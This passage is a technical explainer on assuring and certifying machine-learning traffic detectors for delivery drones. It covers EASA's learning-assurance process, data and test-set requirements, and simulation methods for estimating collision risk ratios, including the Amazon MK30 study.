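DO-178C still applies to that program. Following it can show that the drone's computer multiplies the right numbers in the right order, but not that training produced good numbers. To cover training, EASA uses learning assurance, a set of activities meant to give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean set out its steps in 2020 as a "W-shaped" process. The developer goes from requirements to a trained network, verifies it, converts it into the version that will fly, and verifies that version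 too.

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) gives detailed objectives for each step. The steps are easier to follow with a specific requirement in mind, such as the earlier example in which a camera detector must find at least 84% of intruders on a collision course by the time they are 750 m away.

### Defining where the detector must work

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain, which covers the whole system. For example, a delivery service might fly from dawn to dusk in visibility of at least 5 km. The detector's ODD would add properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It might also be narrower, for instance by excluding times when the sun is less than 15° above the horizon. Outside the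 ODD, the operator has to ground the drone or rely on something else to detect other aircraft.

An assessor asks for the list of parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other, and for evidence that experts in both the aircraft system and machine learning have reviewed them. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests also asking what the system should not be used for.

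The most serious error here is to leave out a parameter. If nobody lists snow on the ground, for example, all the later checks could still pass, because they sort images by the listed parameters. The omission would first show up as a cluster of aircraft that the system failed to detect in winter.

EASA sets these objectives without prescribing a method. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a set of tables for meeting them. They applied their tables to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress the ACAS X tables, and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same use case. A camera detector is harder to specify, and EASA accepts that developers will have to describe some of its conditions in words.

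### Setting requirements for images and labels

Before collecting images, the developer specifies the origin, resolution and accuracy they must have, how people or software will label them, and how to protect them from corruption. The assessor should be able to trace any image in the final data to its original flight and camera, and to repeat every change the developer made to it.

Labels need particular attention because the developer uses them both to train the detector and to score its results. At long range, an aeroplane may cover only a few pixels, and a person labelling the image can miss it. The network then learns to treat such specks as background, and the test counts the network's misses as correct.

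Suppose the test encounters contain 1,000 intruders at 750 m, but the labellers mark only 900. The detector finds 810 of those and none of the unmarked ones. Its measured detection rate is 810 ÷ 900, or 90%, so it appears to meet the 84% requirement even though its true rate is 810 ÷ 1,000, or 81%. Comparing the labels with GPS recordings from the intruders would expose the error, but the same labellers might miss the same intruders on a second look.

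### Checking that the data are complete and representative

Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD. EASA describes one method of checking this, which is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the examples in every combination of ranges. If a developer splits six parameters (sun angle, visibility, terrain, intruder type, direction of approach and closing speed) into five ranges each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Zipline trained its acoustic detector on about 15,000 planned encounters with crewed aircraft, which would average less than one per combination.

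An assessor should ask for counts of separate encounters, because a single encounter can supply hundreds of nearly identical frames. EASA allows developers to fill gaps in the data with rotated, flipped or cropped copies of images, or with synthetic images. Altered copies increase the number of images but still show the same aircraft against the same cloud. If a combination of conditions still has no data, the developer can collect more or remove those conditions from the ODD.

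Data are representative if conditions occur in them about as often as they will in service. Suppose a detector finds 90% of intruders seen against the sky but only 40% of those seen against wooded hills. If hills are the background in 5% of test encounters, the overall detection rate is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40%, or 87.5%, which meets the requirement. If the drone then serves a valley where hills are the background in 20% of encounters, the rate falls to 80%, which does not. The assessor should ask for the detection rate against each background as well as the average, because the separate rates would have revealed the weakness before the drone entered service.

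Standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected mix for simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It also describes using a second program to estimate whether a set of images comes from the intended conditions. The developer checks that program on images from those conditions and on images from outside them.

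MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, concluded that judging completeness requires several methods, chosen case by case, and usually extensive expert work. An assessor therefore cannot judge completeness by a single pass mark.

### Training the network

The developer records the network's structure, the training settings and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. EASA also asks how the loss function relates to the performance that matters. A developer who uses a loss that treats all missed aircraft alike needs to give some justification, because Corso and colleagues reduced near mid-air collisions by giving more weight to the riskiest misses.

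In conventional software, a compiler translates finished code into a form the computer can run. Training does more, because "the whole training process influences the output", according to the second EASA and Daedalean study (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). The assessor therefore asks for details of the computers and software used for training, and for evidence that the developer can repeat the process with similar results.

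Two warning signs can appear at this stage. The first is error that keeps falling on the training images but rises on other images, which means the network is memorising examples instead of learning what aircraft look like. The second is performance that varies widely between training runs. Suppose a developer trains five networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and they find 91%, 90%, 92%, 90% and 78% of intruders. The developer could submit the best one without mentioning the worst, but the spread suggests that small random differences in training can produce a poor detector.

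### Testing on data the developer held back

EASA requires three separate data sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set to measure the final version's performance. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two.

For video, that rule is not strict enough if a "data point" means a single frame. Shuffling the frames before dividing them puts almost identical pictures of the same aeroplane in both the training and test sets, so the test measures memorisation of the training images. An assessor should ask the developer to divide the data by flight, and preferably by aircraft and location too. A large drop in performance on the first flights at a new site would suggest that the original sets were not independent.

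Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence it provides. Suppose a detector must detect at least 84% of 200 independent encounters to pass, and its true detection rate is 82%. It has about a one in four chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests five equally good versions, the chance that at least one passes is about three in four, assuming their results are independent. EASA notes that developers may need a new test set if they change the data or training after a test. The assessor should therefore ask how many versions the developer has tested on the same set.

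Further tests cover conditions in which the detector is most likely to fail. EASA asks for tests with sensor noise, difficult weather such as fog and snow, images from outside the ODD, and inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they don't show how often the conditions will occur. The developer should report the main result per encounter rather than per frame, because misses in successive frames are correlated.

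### Generalisation bounds

A detector usually performs worse on new images than on those used to train it. The difference is the generalisation gap, and EASA asks developers to give a quantified upper limit for it. One kind of limit comes from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N]

- N is the number of training images.
- d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. It generally grows with the number of weights.
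- δ is the accepted probability that the limit does not hold.

For example, a network might have a VC dimension of 1 million, which is small for an image detector, and be trained on 10 million images, with δ at 5%. The first term is then 1,000,000 × ln(20), or about 3 million, and the second is 3. Dividing their sum by 10 million gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55. If the detector misses 5% of aircraft in the training images, the formula guarantees only that it will miss fewer than 60% in new ones, while the example requirement allows it to miss 16%.

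Reducing the gap to 5 percentage points would take more than 3.5 billion independent images, and frames from the same encounter are not independent. The limit is this loose because the formula has to hold for every network of that type, including ones that memorise their training images. EASA acknowledges that for large models these limits are often too high to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

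EASA's alternative is to calculate a limit from test data, without reference to the network's complexity. If the developer chooses the network before the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives:

shortfall < √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × number of independent tests)]

With 1,000 independent encounters and δ at 5%, the true detection rate is at most 3.9 percentage points below the measured one. A developer would need to measure a detection rate of about 88% to support a claim of 84%. This limit is tight enough to be useful, although collecting that many independent encounters takes a lot of work.

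Both formulas assume that the new cases come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones. Smyers and colleagues' detector found 91% of the aircraft in 7,200 simulated test images. If those images were independent, the second formula gives a true detection rate of at least about 89.6%. This bound applies only to further images from the same simulator, not to photographs from a real drone.

### Moving the network onto the drone

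Developers usually train a network on large computers and then simplify it to run on a small one. They freeze the weights, convert the file to a new format and may round each weight, for example from 32 bits to 8, which leaves only 256 possible values. The rounded network may then miss a distant aeroplane that the original only just detected, because the aeroplane's score falls below the detection threshold, while scores for nearby aircraft hardly change.

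EASA asks the developer to state beforehand how far the converted network's outputs may differ from the original's, and to repeat the test with the converted network. An assessor should look for differences especially on images of the most distant aircraft, since an average over all images can hide them.

The network must be fast as well as accurate. In the earlier example, the camera has 2.5 seconds, or 25 frames, to find the aeroplane. If the drone's processor needs 0.4 seconds per frame instead of 0.1, it can process only six frames in that time. The network would then miss more aircraft, even though its output for each image would be the same. The assessor therefore also needs to know the longest processing time per frame on the actual hardware, with all the drone's other software running.

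Existing hardware guidance covers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a developer configures for one task. EASA says graphics processors will need new guidance because their internal tasks can interfere with each other in complex ways and their timing can vary. EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) discusses these problems in an appendix that the partners originally kept confidential.

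### The visual traffic detection studies

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, updated edition) describes the main public attempt to apply this process to finding aircraft by camera, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. An earlier project had developed the W-shaped process using a landing-guidance system as its example. For the second project, the team chose Daedalean's visual traffic detector because it might improve safety, was complex and could be used in more autonomous aircraft.

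The team studied how to preserve a network's performance when moving it to flight hardware, how to combine its detections with a conventional tracker, and how to recognise images outside the intended conditions. It also considered which hazards the network could contribute to and what assurance level it should therefore have. The team concluded that the two projects had examined every step of the process, and it identified points for further research and standards. Because these conclusions concern the method, a developer can use them to organise evidence but cannot take a detection rate from them.

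Daedalean then tried to get a product certified: PilotEye, in which its network detects traffic for the pilot of a crewed aircraft. The avionics maker Avidyne is the applicant. According to *Behind the Scenes*, Daedalean's own account in Future Transport News, the partners follow DO-178C for software, DO-254 for hardware, and the usual standards for the whole system, at level C. The network runs on an FPGA.

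Daedalean dates the application to December 2021. In April 2022, the FAA and EASA each issued a project-specific document on how to handle the network, and the company planned certification for 2023. Such documents can support the approval of one product without creating a general process for approving others. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, and lists collision avoidance among the promising uses.

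### Which documents are in force

Neither Europe nor the United States yet has a binding general standard for approving a learned detector. EASA's 2024 concept paper is guidance, and its NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, is a proposed amendment that would create detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in line with the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It leaves reinforcement learning for later, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA says the rulemaking affects manufacturers of unmanned aircraft, among others.

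ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324, would make learning assurance an industry standard. The committee received about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft in late October, with a target date of 31 December.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets principles and priorities for developing assurance methods. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the roadmap says the aviation industry lacks such methods. Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a certification path early.

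| Document | What it would require of a developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Evidence for each step from ODD to flight hardware | Published as guidance, not binding |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Compliance with specifications for AI trustworthiness | Proposal, not in force |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | A development process with objectives that depend on the safety effect | Draft |
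| FAA roadmap | No specific technical evidence | Published as a plan, not binding |

For delivery drones in Europe's "specific" category, an authority can use the EASA objectives as a list of questions when it judges the operator's evidence.

### Limits on autonomy, online learning and reinforcement learning

The 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or acts automatically under human oversight (Level 2). A detector that shows traffic to a pilot fits Level 1. A drone that detects an aeroplane and manoeuvres within ten seconds leaves little time for human oversight, so it may belong in Level 3 (advanced automation). Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent. The consultation on it closed on 12 August 2026.

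The first issue of ARP6983 will apply only up to level C. That could exclude a network whose failure alone might cause a catastrophic collision, unless other equipment reduces the consequences. The limit may matter less for small drones than for air taxis, because ASTM's limits on equipment failures in small drones are fairly loose.

EASA will not accept online learning, in which a network continues to adjust its weights in service, at this stage. It asks applicants to confirm that their system cannot do it. ARP6983 also excludes online learning. The reason is that a network that changes after testing is no longer the one the developer tested. Developers can still collect images in service and train a new version on the ground, but that version needs its own approval.

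A network trained by reinforcement learning learns avoidance by trial and error in a simulator, so it has no labelled images for an assessor to check. Evidence about the quality of the simulator and the reward replaces much of the data evidence. Proposed Issue 03 covers this kind of learning, but the first issue of ARP6983 does not, and EUROCAE plans to complete its analysis of the gaps in June 2027. A network trained to copy the ACAS X table is a simpler case because its training is supervised, with the table supplying a correct answer for every example.

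## Estimating the risk ratio in simulation

A system with a carefully trained detector can still avoid too few aircraft, so the developer has to estimate the risk ratio (RR) of the complete system from the outcomes of encounters. Developers simulate most of these encounters because those on course for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) are too rare and too dangerous to fly in large numbers.

### From sampled encounters to a risk ratio

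The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by running many randomly chosen cases. It has four steps:

1. Draw an encounter at random from an encounter model, a probabilistic model fitted to recorded traffic. The draw sets the intruder's path, and the developer pairs it with a planned route for the drone.
2. Simulate the encounter with the drone holding its route, and record whether an NMAC occurs.
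3. Simulate the same encounter with the detect-and-avoid system switched on, and record the outcome again.
4. After thousands of encounters, divide the number of NMACs with the system by the number without it.

Running each encounter twice makes the comparison fair, because both counts come from the same set of intruders. It also shows what the system changed in each encounter. Callari and colleagues sorted their 10,000 pairs of simulations for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone by that change. The table shows the results for the better of their two avoidance rules.

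| | No collision with the system | Collision with the system |
|---|---|---|
| **No collision without it** | 9,011 | 9 (induced) |
| **Collision without it** | 955 (avoided) | 25 (unresolved) |

The risk ratio is (25 + 9) ÷ (955 + 25) = 34 ÷ 980 = 3.47%. Of this, 2.55 percentage points come from collisions the system failed to prevent and 0.92 from collisions it caused.

Simulation can reveal induced collisions only if the encounter set includes encounters that would have ended harmlessly without avoidance. Corso and colleagues tested their detectors only on encounters that would have been NMACs without avoidance. Such a set is efficient for comparing detectors, but the resulting RR counts only the NMACs that the system fails to prevent and leaves out those that its manoeuvres would cause.

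The count of 34 also depends partly on chance, since another 10,000 encounters from the same model might give 28 or 41. Callari and colleagues treated the count as a Poisson variable, the standard description of rare independent events, and took the 980 as fixed. If the true average were 45.3 collisions, a count of 34 or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The upper 95% confidence limit on the RR is therefore 45.3 ÷ 980, or 4.62%. This limit accounts only for chance in the draw. Running more simulations would bring it closer to the estimated RR, but would not correct an error caused by unrealistic traffic in the encounter model.

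### How Lincoln Laboratory builds encounter models

The most widely used encounter models in the United States come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, which first had to collect enough examples of encounters. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) reports that the laboratory extracted 427,367 encounters from about 130 radars, whereas the 1984 model that supported the introduction of TCAS used 1,683 from 12 radar sites.

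Even that many recorded encounters include too few near collisions to test a system directly, so the model has to generate new encounters that resemble the recorded ones. It describes an aircraft by its airspeed, acceleration, vertical rate, turn rate, altitude layer and class of airspace. It then moves the aircraft forward in short steps as a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The aircraft can therefore manoeuvre several times in one encounter, as real aircraft often do. Earlier models allowed only one turn and one vertical manoeuvre.

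The difficulty is the number of probabilities to estimate. A hypothetical model might divide vertical rate, turn rate and acceleration into nine ranges each, and use four altitude layers and four airspace classes. It would have 9 × 9 × 9 × 4 × 4 = 11,664 possible present states and 729 possible next combinations of the three rates. A complete table would need about 8.5 million probabilities, and most of its entries would have no data.

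A Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities by recording which variables directly affect which others. Suppose the next vertical rate depends only on the present vertical rate, the altitude layer and the airspace class. Its table then has 9 × 4 × 4 × 9 = 1,296 probabilities, and three such tables have 3,888. In the real model, the network reduced the number from hundreds of millions to thousands.

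The laboratory chose these dependencies using both judgement and a score for how likely each alternative network was to have produced the recorded data. A network with too few links misses real patterns, such as aircraft climbing and descending more often near airports, while one with too many leaves too little data to estimate each probability.

The model uses one network to draw the aircraft's starting state and another to draw the changes at each later step. To build a three-minute path with one-second steps, the simulator uses the first network once and the second 180 times.

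### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

If a controller has warned one pilot about the other aircraft, the two flight paths are related, because the pilot may already be turning away when the encounter begins. A correlated model therefore samples both paths together, along with the approach angle and miss distance. An uncorrelated model samples each path separately, assuming that the aircraft met by chance.

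Lincoln Laboratory used transponder codes to separate the two kinds of encounter. In the United States, aircraft flying visually without air traffic services normally transmit the code 1200, while controllers assign individual codes to other aircraft. The laboratory built the correlated model from encounters in which at least one aircraft had an individual code, and the uncorrelated model from the tracks of 1200-code aircraft.

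Low-flying drones mostly need the uncorrelated kind, and many of the aircraft they must detect have no transponder. Radar can detect these aircraft only by their reflections, which give no altitude and are easily lost in clutter. The laboratory therefore uses 1200-code aircraft in their place, since both groups are mostly small aeroplanes that fly low and manoeuvre often.

The stand-in does not work for most gliders, balloons and ultralights, which fly differently. A drone is also least likely to receive a signal from these aircraft. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) cites an FAA study which found that more than 71% of light-sport aircraft, 85% of gliders and 95% of lighter-than-air craft carried no transponder. The laboratory built models for them from satellite-navigation recordings, but had to keep the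 models separate because nobody knew how common each type was.

### Pairing an intruder with a drone

Simulating an encounter also requires a drone trajectory, but there were few recorded long-distance drone flights to build a model from. In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, Weinert, Edwards and colleagues instead generated routes from maps, assuming that an inspection drone follows the power line, railway or pipeline it inspects. Power lines alone gave 12.4 million waypoints across 16 US states and territories. The routes show where drones might fly but not how often, and the researchers left parcel delivery for later work.

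The simulator then places the two paths so that the aircraft come close. For a test of collision avoidance, the encounter usually starts 30 to 60 seconds before closest approach. A test of whether the aircraft stay well clear has to start earlier, while they are still outside the well-clear boundary. If the intruder started inside the detector's range, the simulation would credit the system with a detection it did not have to make.

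The developer must also decide how much weight to give each encounter. Aircraft with a higher closing speed meet more often, so some analysts weight encounters by relative speed. Suppose a system has an RR of 0.1 when an intruder overtakes at a relative speed of 20 m/s and 0.4 when one approaches head-on at 80 m/s, and the set contains equal numbers of unmitigated NMACs of each kind. With equal weights the RR is 0.25. Weighting by speed gives (20 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.4) ÷ 100, or 0.34, which exceeds ASTM's limit of 0.30. Equal weighting gives the more favourable result in this example, although Weinert and colleagues call it the simpler and more conservative choice.

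### The Amazon Prime Air study

Callari and colleagues applied this procedure to a drone already in service. The intruders were helicopters, fixed-wing aeroplanes, ultralights and hot-air balloons. The paths of the first three came from Lincoln Laboratory's uncorrelated models. The team rotated each path to a random heading and moved it to meet the drone's route. They wrote their own balloon model because the published one lacked the accelerations and turn rates that the simulator needed.

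The simulation ran in steps of a tenth of a second, using an exact model of the MK30's flight controller and the real drone's tracking software. A statistical model replaced only the cameras and the neural network. At each step, it reported the intruder with a probability that depended on distance, and added position errors like those of the real detector. This makes thousands of runs practical, but only flight data can show whether the statistical model misses aircraft in the same way as the real detector.

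The team compared two rules for choosing a manoeuvre: steering directly away from the predicted passing point, and leaving the plane that contains both aircraft's velocities. A collision means entering the cylinder of 7 m radius around the drone or, for balloons, the sphere of 17.5 m radius. The table gives induced collisions in brackets.

| Intruder | Encounters | Collisions, no avoidance | Steer away: collisions | Steer away: RR | Leave the plane: collisions | Leave the plane: RR | Upper 95% limit, leave the plane |
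|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 1,339 | 566 | 1 (0) | 0.18% | 1 (0) | 0.18% | 0.84% |
| Fixed-wing | 2,679 | 118 | 22 (9) | 18.64% | 12 (1) | 10.17% | 16.48% |
| Helicopter | 4,585 | 234 | 38 (22) | 16.24% | 16 (5) | 6.84% | 10.39% |
| Ultralight | 1,397 | 62 | 20 (17) | 32.26% | 5 (3) | 8.06% | 16.96% |
| All | 10,000 | 980 | 81 (48) | 8.27% | 34 (9) | 3.47% | 4.62% |

Leaving the plane led to 47 fewer collisions than steering away, mainly because it seldom moved the drone into the path of an aircraft that would have missed. Such induced collisions accounted for 39 of the 47. Of the collisions that would have happened anyway, leaving the plane failed to prevent 25 and steering away failed to prevent 33. With ultralights, 17 of the 20 collisions when steering away were induced. Steering away probably induces collisions because an error in the estimated distance can put the predicted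 passing point on the wrong side of the drone, which then steers towards the intruder's actual path.

Both rules faced identical encounters, so the team could also compare them case by case. In 65 encounters, exactly one rule led to a collision: steering away in 56 and leaving the plane in 9. If the rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a billion trials. Leaving the plane also did better for helicopters, aeroplanes and ultralights separately.

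This result did not hold when the team halved the vertical room to 15 m. The RR for leaving the plane then rose to 12.7%, while the RR for steering away was only 8.8%. Leaving the plane means a mostly vertical manoeuvre in the large majority of encounters, so the change halved the separation the drone could achieve. Steering away lost little because it spreads the manoeuvres more evenly across directions. Callari and colleagues conclude that a rule for such a space should account for how far the drone can move in each direction. An operator whose routes have a low ceiling could not rely on the 3.47% figure.

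The study compares two avoidance rules and does not claim that the drone complies with any standard. Its RR can't be compared with ASTM's limit of 0.30 or SORA's of 0.33, because those limits apply to NMACs and its RR is based on passes within a few metres. The study also reports no loss-of-well-clear ratio.

### A risk ratio belongs to a traffic mix

Balloons made up 13% of the encounters but 58% of the collisions without avoidance. Without avoidance, 42% of balloon encounters ended in a collision, compared with 5% of the others. The main reason is probably the balloons' larger collision volume. Seen from the side, the balloon's sphere covers about 960 square metres, almost ten times the 98 square metres of the cylinder used for other aircraft. Balloons are also slow, and the drone avoided nearly all of them.

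Removing the balloons raises the better rule's RR from 3.5% to 8.0% (33 ÷ 414), with an upper 95% limit of 10.7% by the same Poisson calculation. For steering away, the RR rises from 8.3% to 19.3% (80 ÷ 414). The drone, its detector and its avoidance rules are the same in both calculations.

An operator can adapt the result to local traffic by averaging the ratios for each type:

overall RR = sum over intruder types of (share of unmitigated collisions × RR for that type)

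The shares in this formula are fractions of the collisions that would happen without the system, not of flights. The table applies the formula to some invented places.

| Share of unmitigated collisions | RR, steer away | RR, leave the plane |
|---|---|---|
| As in the study (58% balloons) | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Near a hospital: 90% helicopters, 10% fixed-wing | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| Farmland: 80% fixed-wing, 20% helicopters | 18.2% | 9.5% |
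| Near an ultralight club: 80% ultralights, 20% fixed-wing | 29.5% | 8.5% |

Callari and colleagues weighted all encounters equally and did not try to match the mix of types to real traffic. They therefore recommend using the ratio for each type when applying the results to other airspace. These ratios are less certain than the overall ratio because each is based on fewer collisions. For the better rule, the upper limit is 4.62% overall but 17.0% for ultralights, which had only 62 unmitigated collisions. A developer who wanted a single figure for any mix of these four types would have to quote about 17%.

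Crewed aviation has the same problem. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that ACAS X, compared with TCAS, reduced the probability of an NMAC by about 17% on one set of simulated encounters, 20% on another and 54% on a third. A manufacturer could truthfully quote any of these figures, so a regulator needs to know which set of encounters produced the figure and why the manufacturer chose that set.

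One remedy is to require a pass on every aircraft type, so that good results against easy intruders can't hide poor results against difficult ones. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) advises developers testing against ASTM's standard to use separate models for helicopters, single-engine aeroplanes and multi-engine aeroplanes, and to meet the requirement on each. Encounter models contain no information about traffic density, so without other data it is hard to justify giving one type more weight than another.

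### Importance sampling

Direct sampling worked for the MK30 because, without avoidance, almost a tenth of the encounters ended in a collision. It becomes impractical for much rarer events. Katz and colleagues note that if the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulations.

Importance sampling draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of encounter x in the encounter model and q(x) is its probability in the altered one, then:

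P(NMAC) ≈ (1 ÷ N) × sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over the sampled encounters that end in an NMAC

N is the total number of encounters sampled. If the altered model draws an encounter 50 times too often, an NMAC in that encounter counts as one fiftieth of an NMAC. To get the risk ratio, the developer computes this weighted sum with and without the system, then divides the first by the second.

Suppose 1% of intruders turn sharply towards the drone at the last moment. The drone fails to avoid 20% of these and avoids all the others, so the true probability of an NMAC is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. Among 1,000 encounters drawn directly, the developer expects two NMACs and has a 14% chance of seeing none.

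If half of the 1,000 simulated intruders make the sharp turn instead, about 100 encounters end in an NMAC. Each NMAC has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is still 100 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002. Its typical error is about 10% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 55,000 encounters to match that.

The method can mislead if the developer is wrong about which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the drone also fails against one in 1,000 of the intruders that do not turn. The true probability is then about 0.003. The 500 such encounters in the altered sample contain no failure about 60% of the time, and the estimate stays near 0.002. If one failure does appear, its weight is 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98, as much as 99 failures against turning intruders, and the estimate rises to about 0.004. An assessor should therefore ask for the largest weights as well as the result, and for a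 check using some encounters drawn directly from the original distribution.

This matters particularly for learned components, because engineers may not guess which ordinary-looking encounters a neural network will handle badly, even if they can guess that a late turn is hard for any system.

### The cross-entropy method

The developer can use the cross-entropy method to find the altered model by repeated trials instead of guessing it. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn) describes the method as an adaptive form of importance sampling.

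The ideal altered model would contain only encounters that end in an NMAC, in their true proportions. Every weight would then be the same and equal to the probability being sought. Nobody can write that model down without already knowing the answer, so the method looks for the closest match within a family of simple distributions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

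divergence = average of ln(ideal probability ÷ altered probability), over encounters drawn from the ideal model

Suppose an intruder's turn rate towards the drone follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1° per second, and an NMAC occurs whenever the rate exceeds 3° per second. Only about 1.35 in 1,000 encounters would then result in an NMAC.

- In the first round, the developer draws 1,000 encounters and keeps the 100 with the smallest miss distances. Their average turn rate is about 1.75°, so the next bell curve is centred there.
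- In the second round, about 107 of 1,000 encounters are NMACs. The developer weights each by p ÷ q, so that milder and more likely turns count for more, and fits a new curve. Its centre moves to about 3.3°.
- In the third round, about 610 of 1,000 encounters are NMACs, and their weights add up to about 1.35. The estimate is therefore 1.35 in 1,000, now based on hundreds of NMACs instead of one or two.

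A curve centred on turns in one direction will hardly ever produce a turn in the other. If turns in the other direction also cause NMACs, the method can find the first kind of failure and miss the second. This is harder to notice in real encounters, which vary in dozens of ways, than in an example with one variable.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some searches look for failures without trying to measure how often they happen. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program controls the uncertain parts of an encounter, such as the other pilot's turns, and tries to bring about an NMAC by the most likely route. Lee and colleagues give it this reward:

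reward = sum of ln(likelihood of each step) + a bonus if there is an NMAC, or − the miss distance if there is not

The miss distance steers the search towards closer passes until it finds an NMAC. The logarithms then steer it towards likelier versions of the event. For example, if one path to an NMAC needs a single one-in-100 manoeuvre, the logarithm of its probability is −4.6. A path that needs three one-in-ten manoeuvres has a probability of one in 1,000 and a logarithm of −6.9, so the program ranks the first path higher.

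The method controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator and needs no access to the system's internal workings, so it can test finished software, including a trained network. Lee and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X that the FAA supplied as a compiled file. They searched 100 starting positions for two aircraft and found NMACs from 18 of them. Direct sampling found none in the same computing time.

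Many of the failures had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to respond, so a climb instruction that was correct when issued brought them together. With three aircraft, the search found cases where all three received the same instruction and closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this coordination problem and were working on it.

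The team also searched for encounters in which only one system failed. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had an NMAC and 39 on which only TCAS did. A drone developer could run the same kind of search on each new version of a detector or avoidance network to find encounters that the old version handled but the new one does not.

None of these counts is a failure rate. The 18 in 100 is the share of searches that found a failure, and a longer search could raise it without any change in the system. The likelihoods do not add up to a failure rate either. The value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one NMAC is the probability density of one exact path, and countless similar paths would end in the same way. A search that finds nothing is inconclusive, because failures may exist where the program did not look. Developers can use the results to decide what to fix, but the repaired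 system still needs a separate estimate of its RR.

### What encounter models may miss

All these methods depend on the encounter model, which is weakest where delivery drones fly. The original radar-based models stop at 500 ft above the ground because radar positions are too uncertain below that. Newer ones use ADS-B signals collected by volunteers' receivers and reach down to 50 ft, which still excludes an aeroplane spraying crops at 20 ft. Their coverage at low altitude also varies widely from place to place.

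Helicopters fly lower than other aircraft. Underhill and Weinert found that more than half of the helicopter observations fell between 500 and 1,200 ft, compared with less than a quarter for other types. When they compared simulated paths from the old radar model and the new helicopter models, only 50% started in the same combination of altitude layer and airspace class. The paths were much more alike in vertical rate and turn rate, which overlapped by 93% and 95%. The old model's error was therefore mainly in where helicopters fly. Even the new models include few helicopters at 30 knots or less, so they provide little information about one that hovers beside a power line.

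ADS-B data also omit aircraft that do not transmit. Underhill and Weinert argue that the models can still represent these aircraft, because the single-engine aeroplanes in the ADS-B data fly much like those in the older radar data. They are less confident about multi-engine aeroplanes, and the argument does not extend to ultralights. Callari and colleagues say their ultralight paths came from models trained on visual-flight traffic. If these were the models based on transponder code 1200, the ultralight results rest on paths that Kochenderfer and colleagues considered unsuitable for ultralights.

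The models lose some detail even where there are data. They divide altitude into layers and treat every height within a layer as equally likely, so they cannot represent local helicopters following a river at 300 ft. They treat most of North America as a single region. They also leave out terrain and buildings, which can hide an aircraft from a camera or block the drone's escape.

New kinds of aircraft have no recorded traffic. For air taxis, Katz and colleagues say modellers must rely on expert knowledge until there are enough data. A simulation built this way can still compare two designs, but the accuracy of its RR depends on how well the experts guess how these aircraft will fly. Modellers will need to recalculate the RR once the aircraft are in service.

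An intruder drawn from an uncorrelated model never reacts to the drone. A real pilot who sees the drone may turn away, which would make the simulated RR too high, or dive just as the drone descends, which would make the RR too low. Callari and colleagues' simulated intruders follow their original paths whatever the drone does, so neither effect appears in their results.

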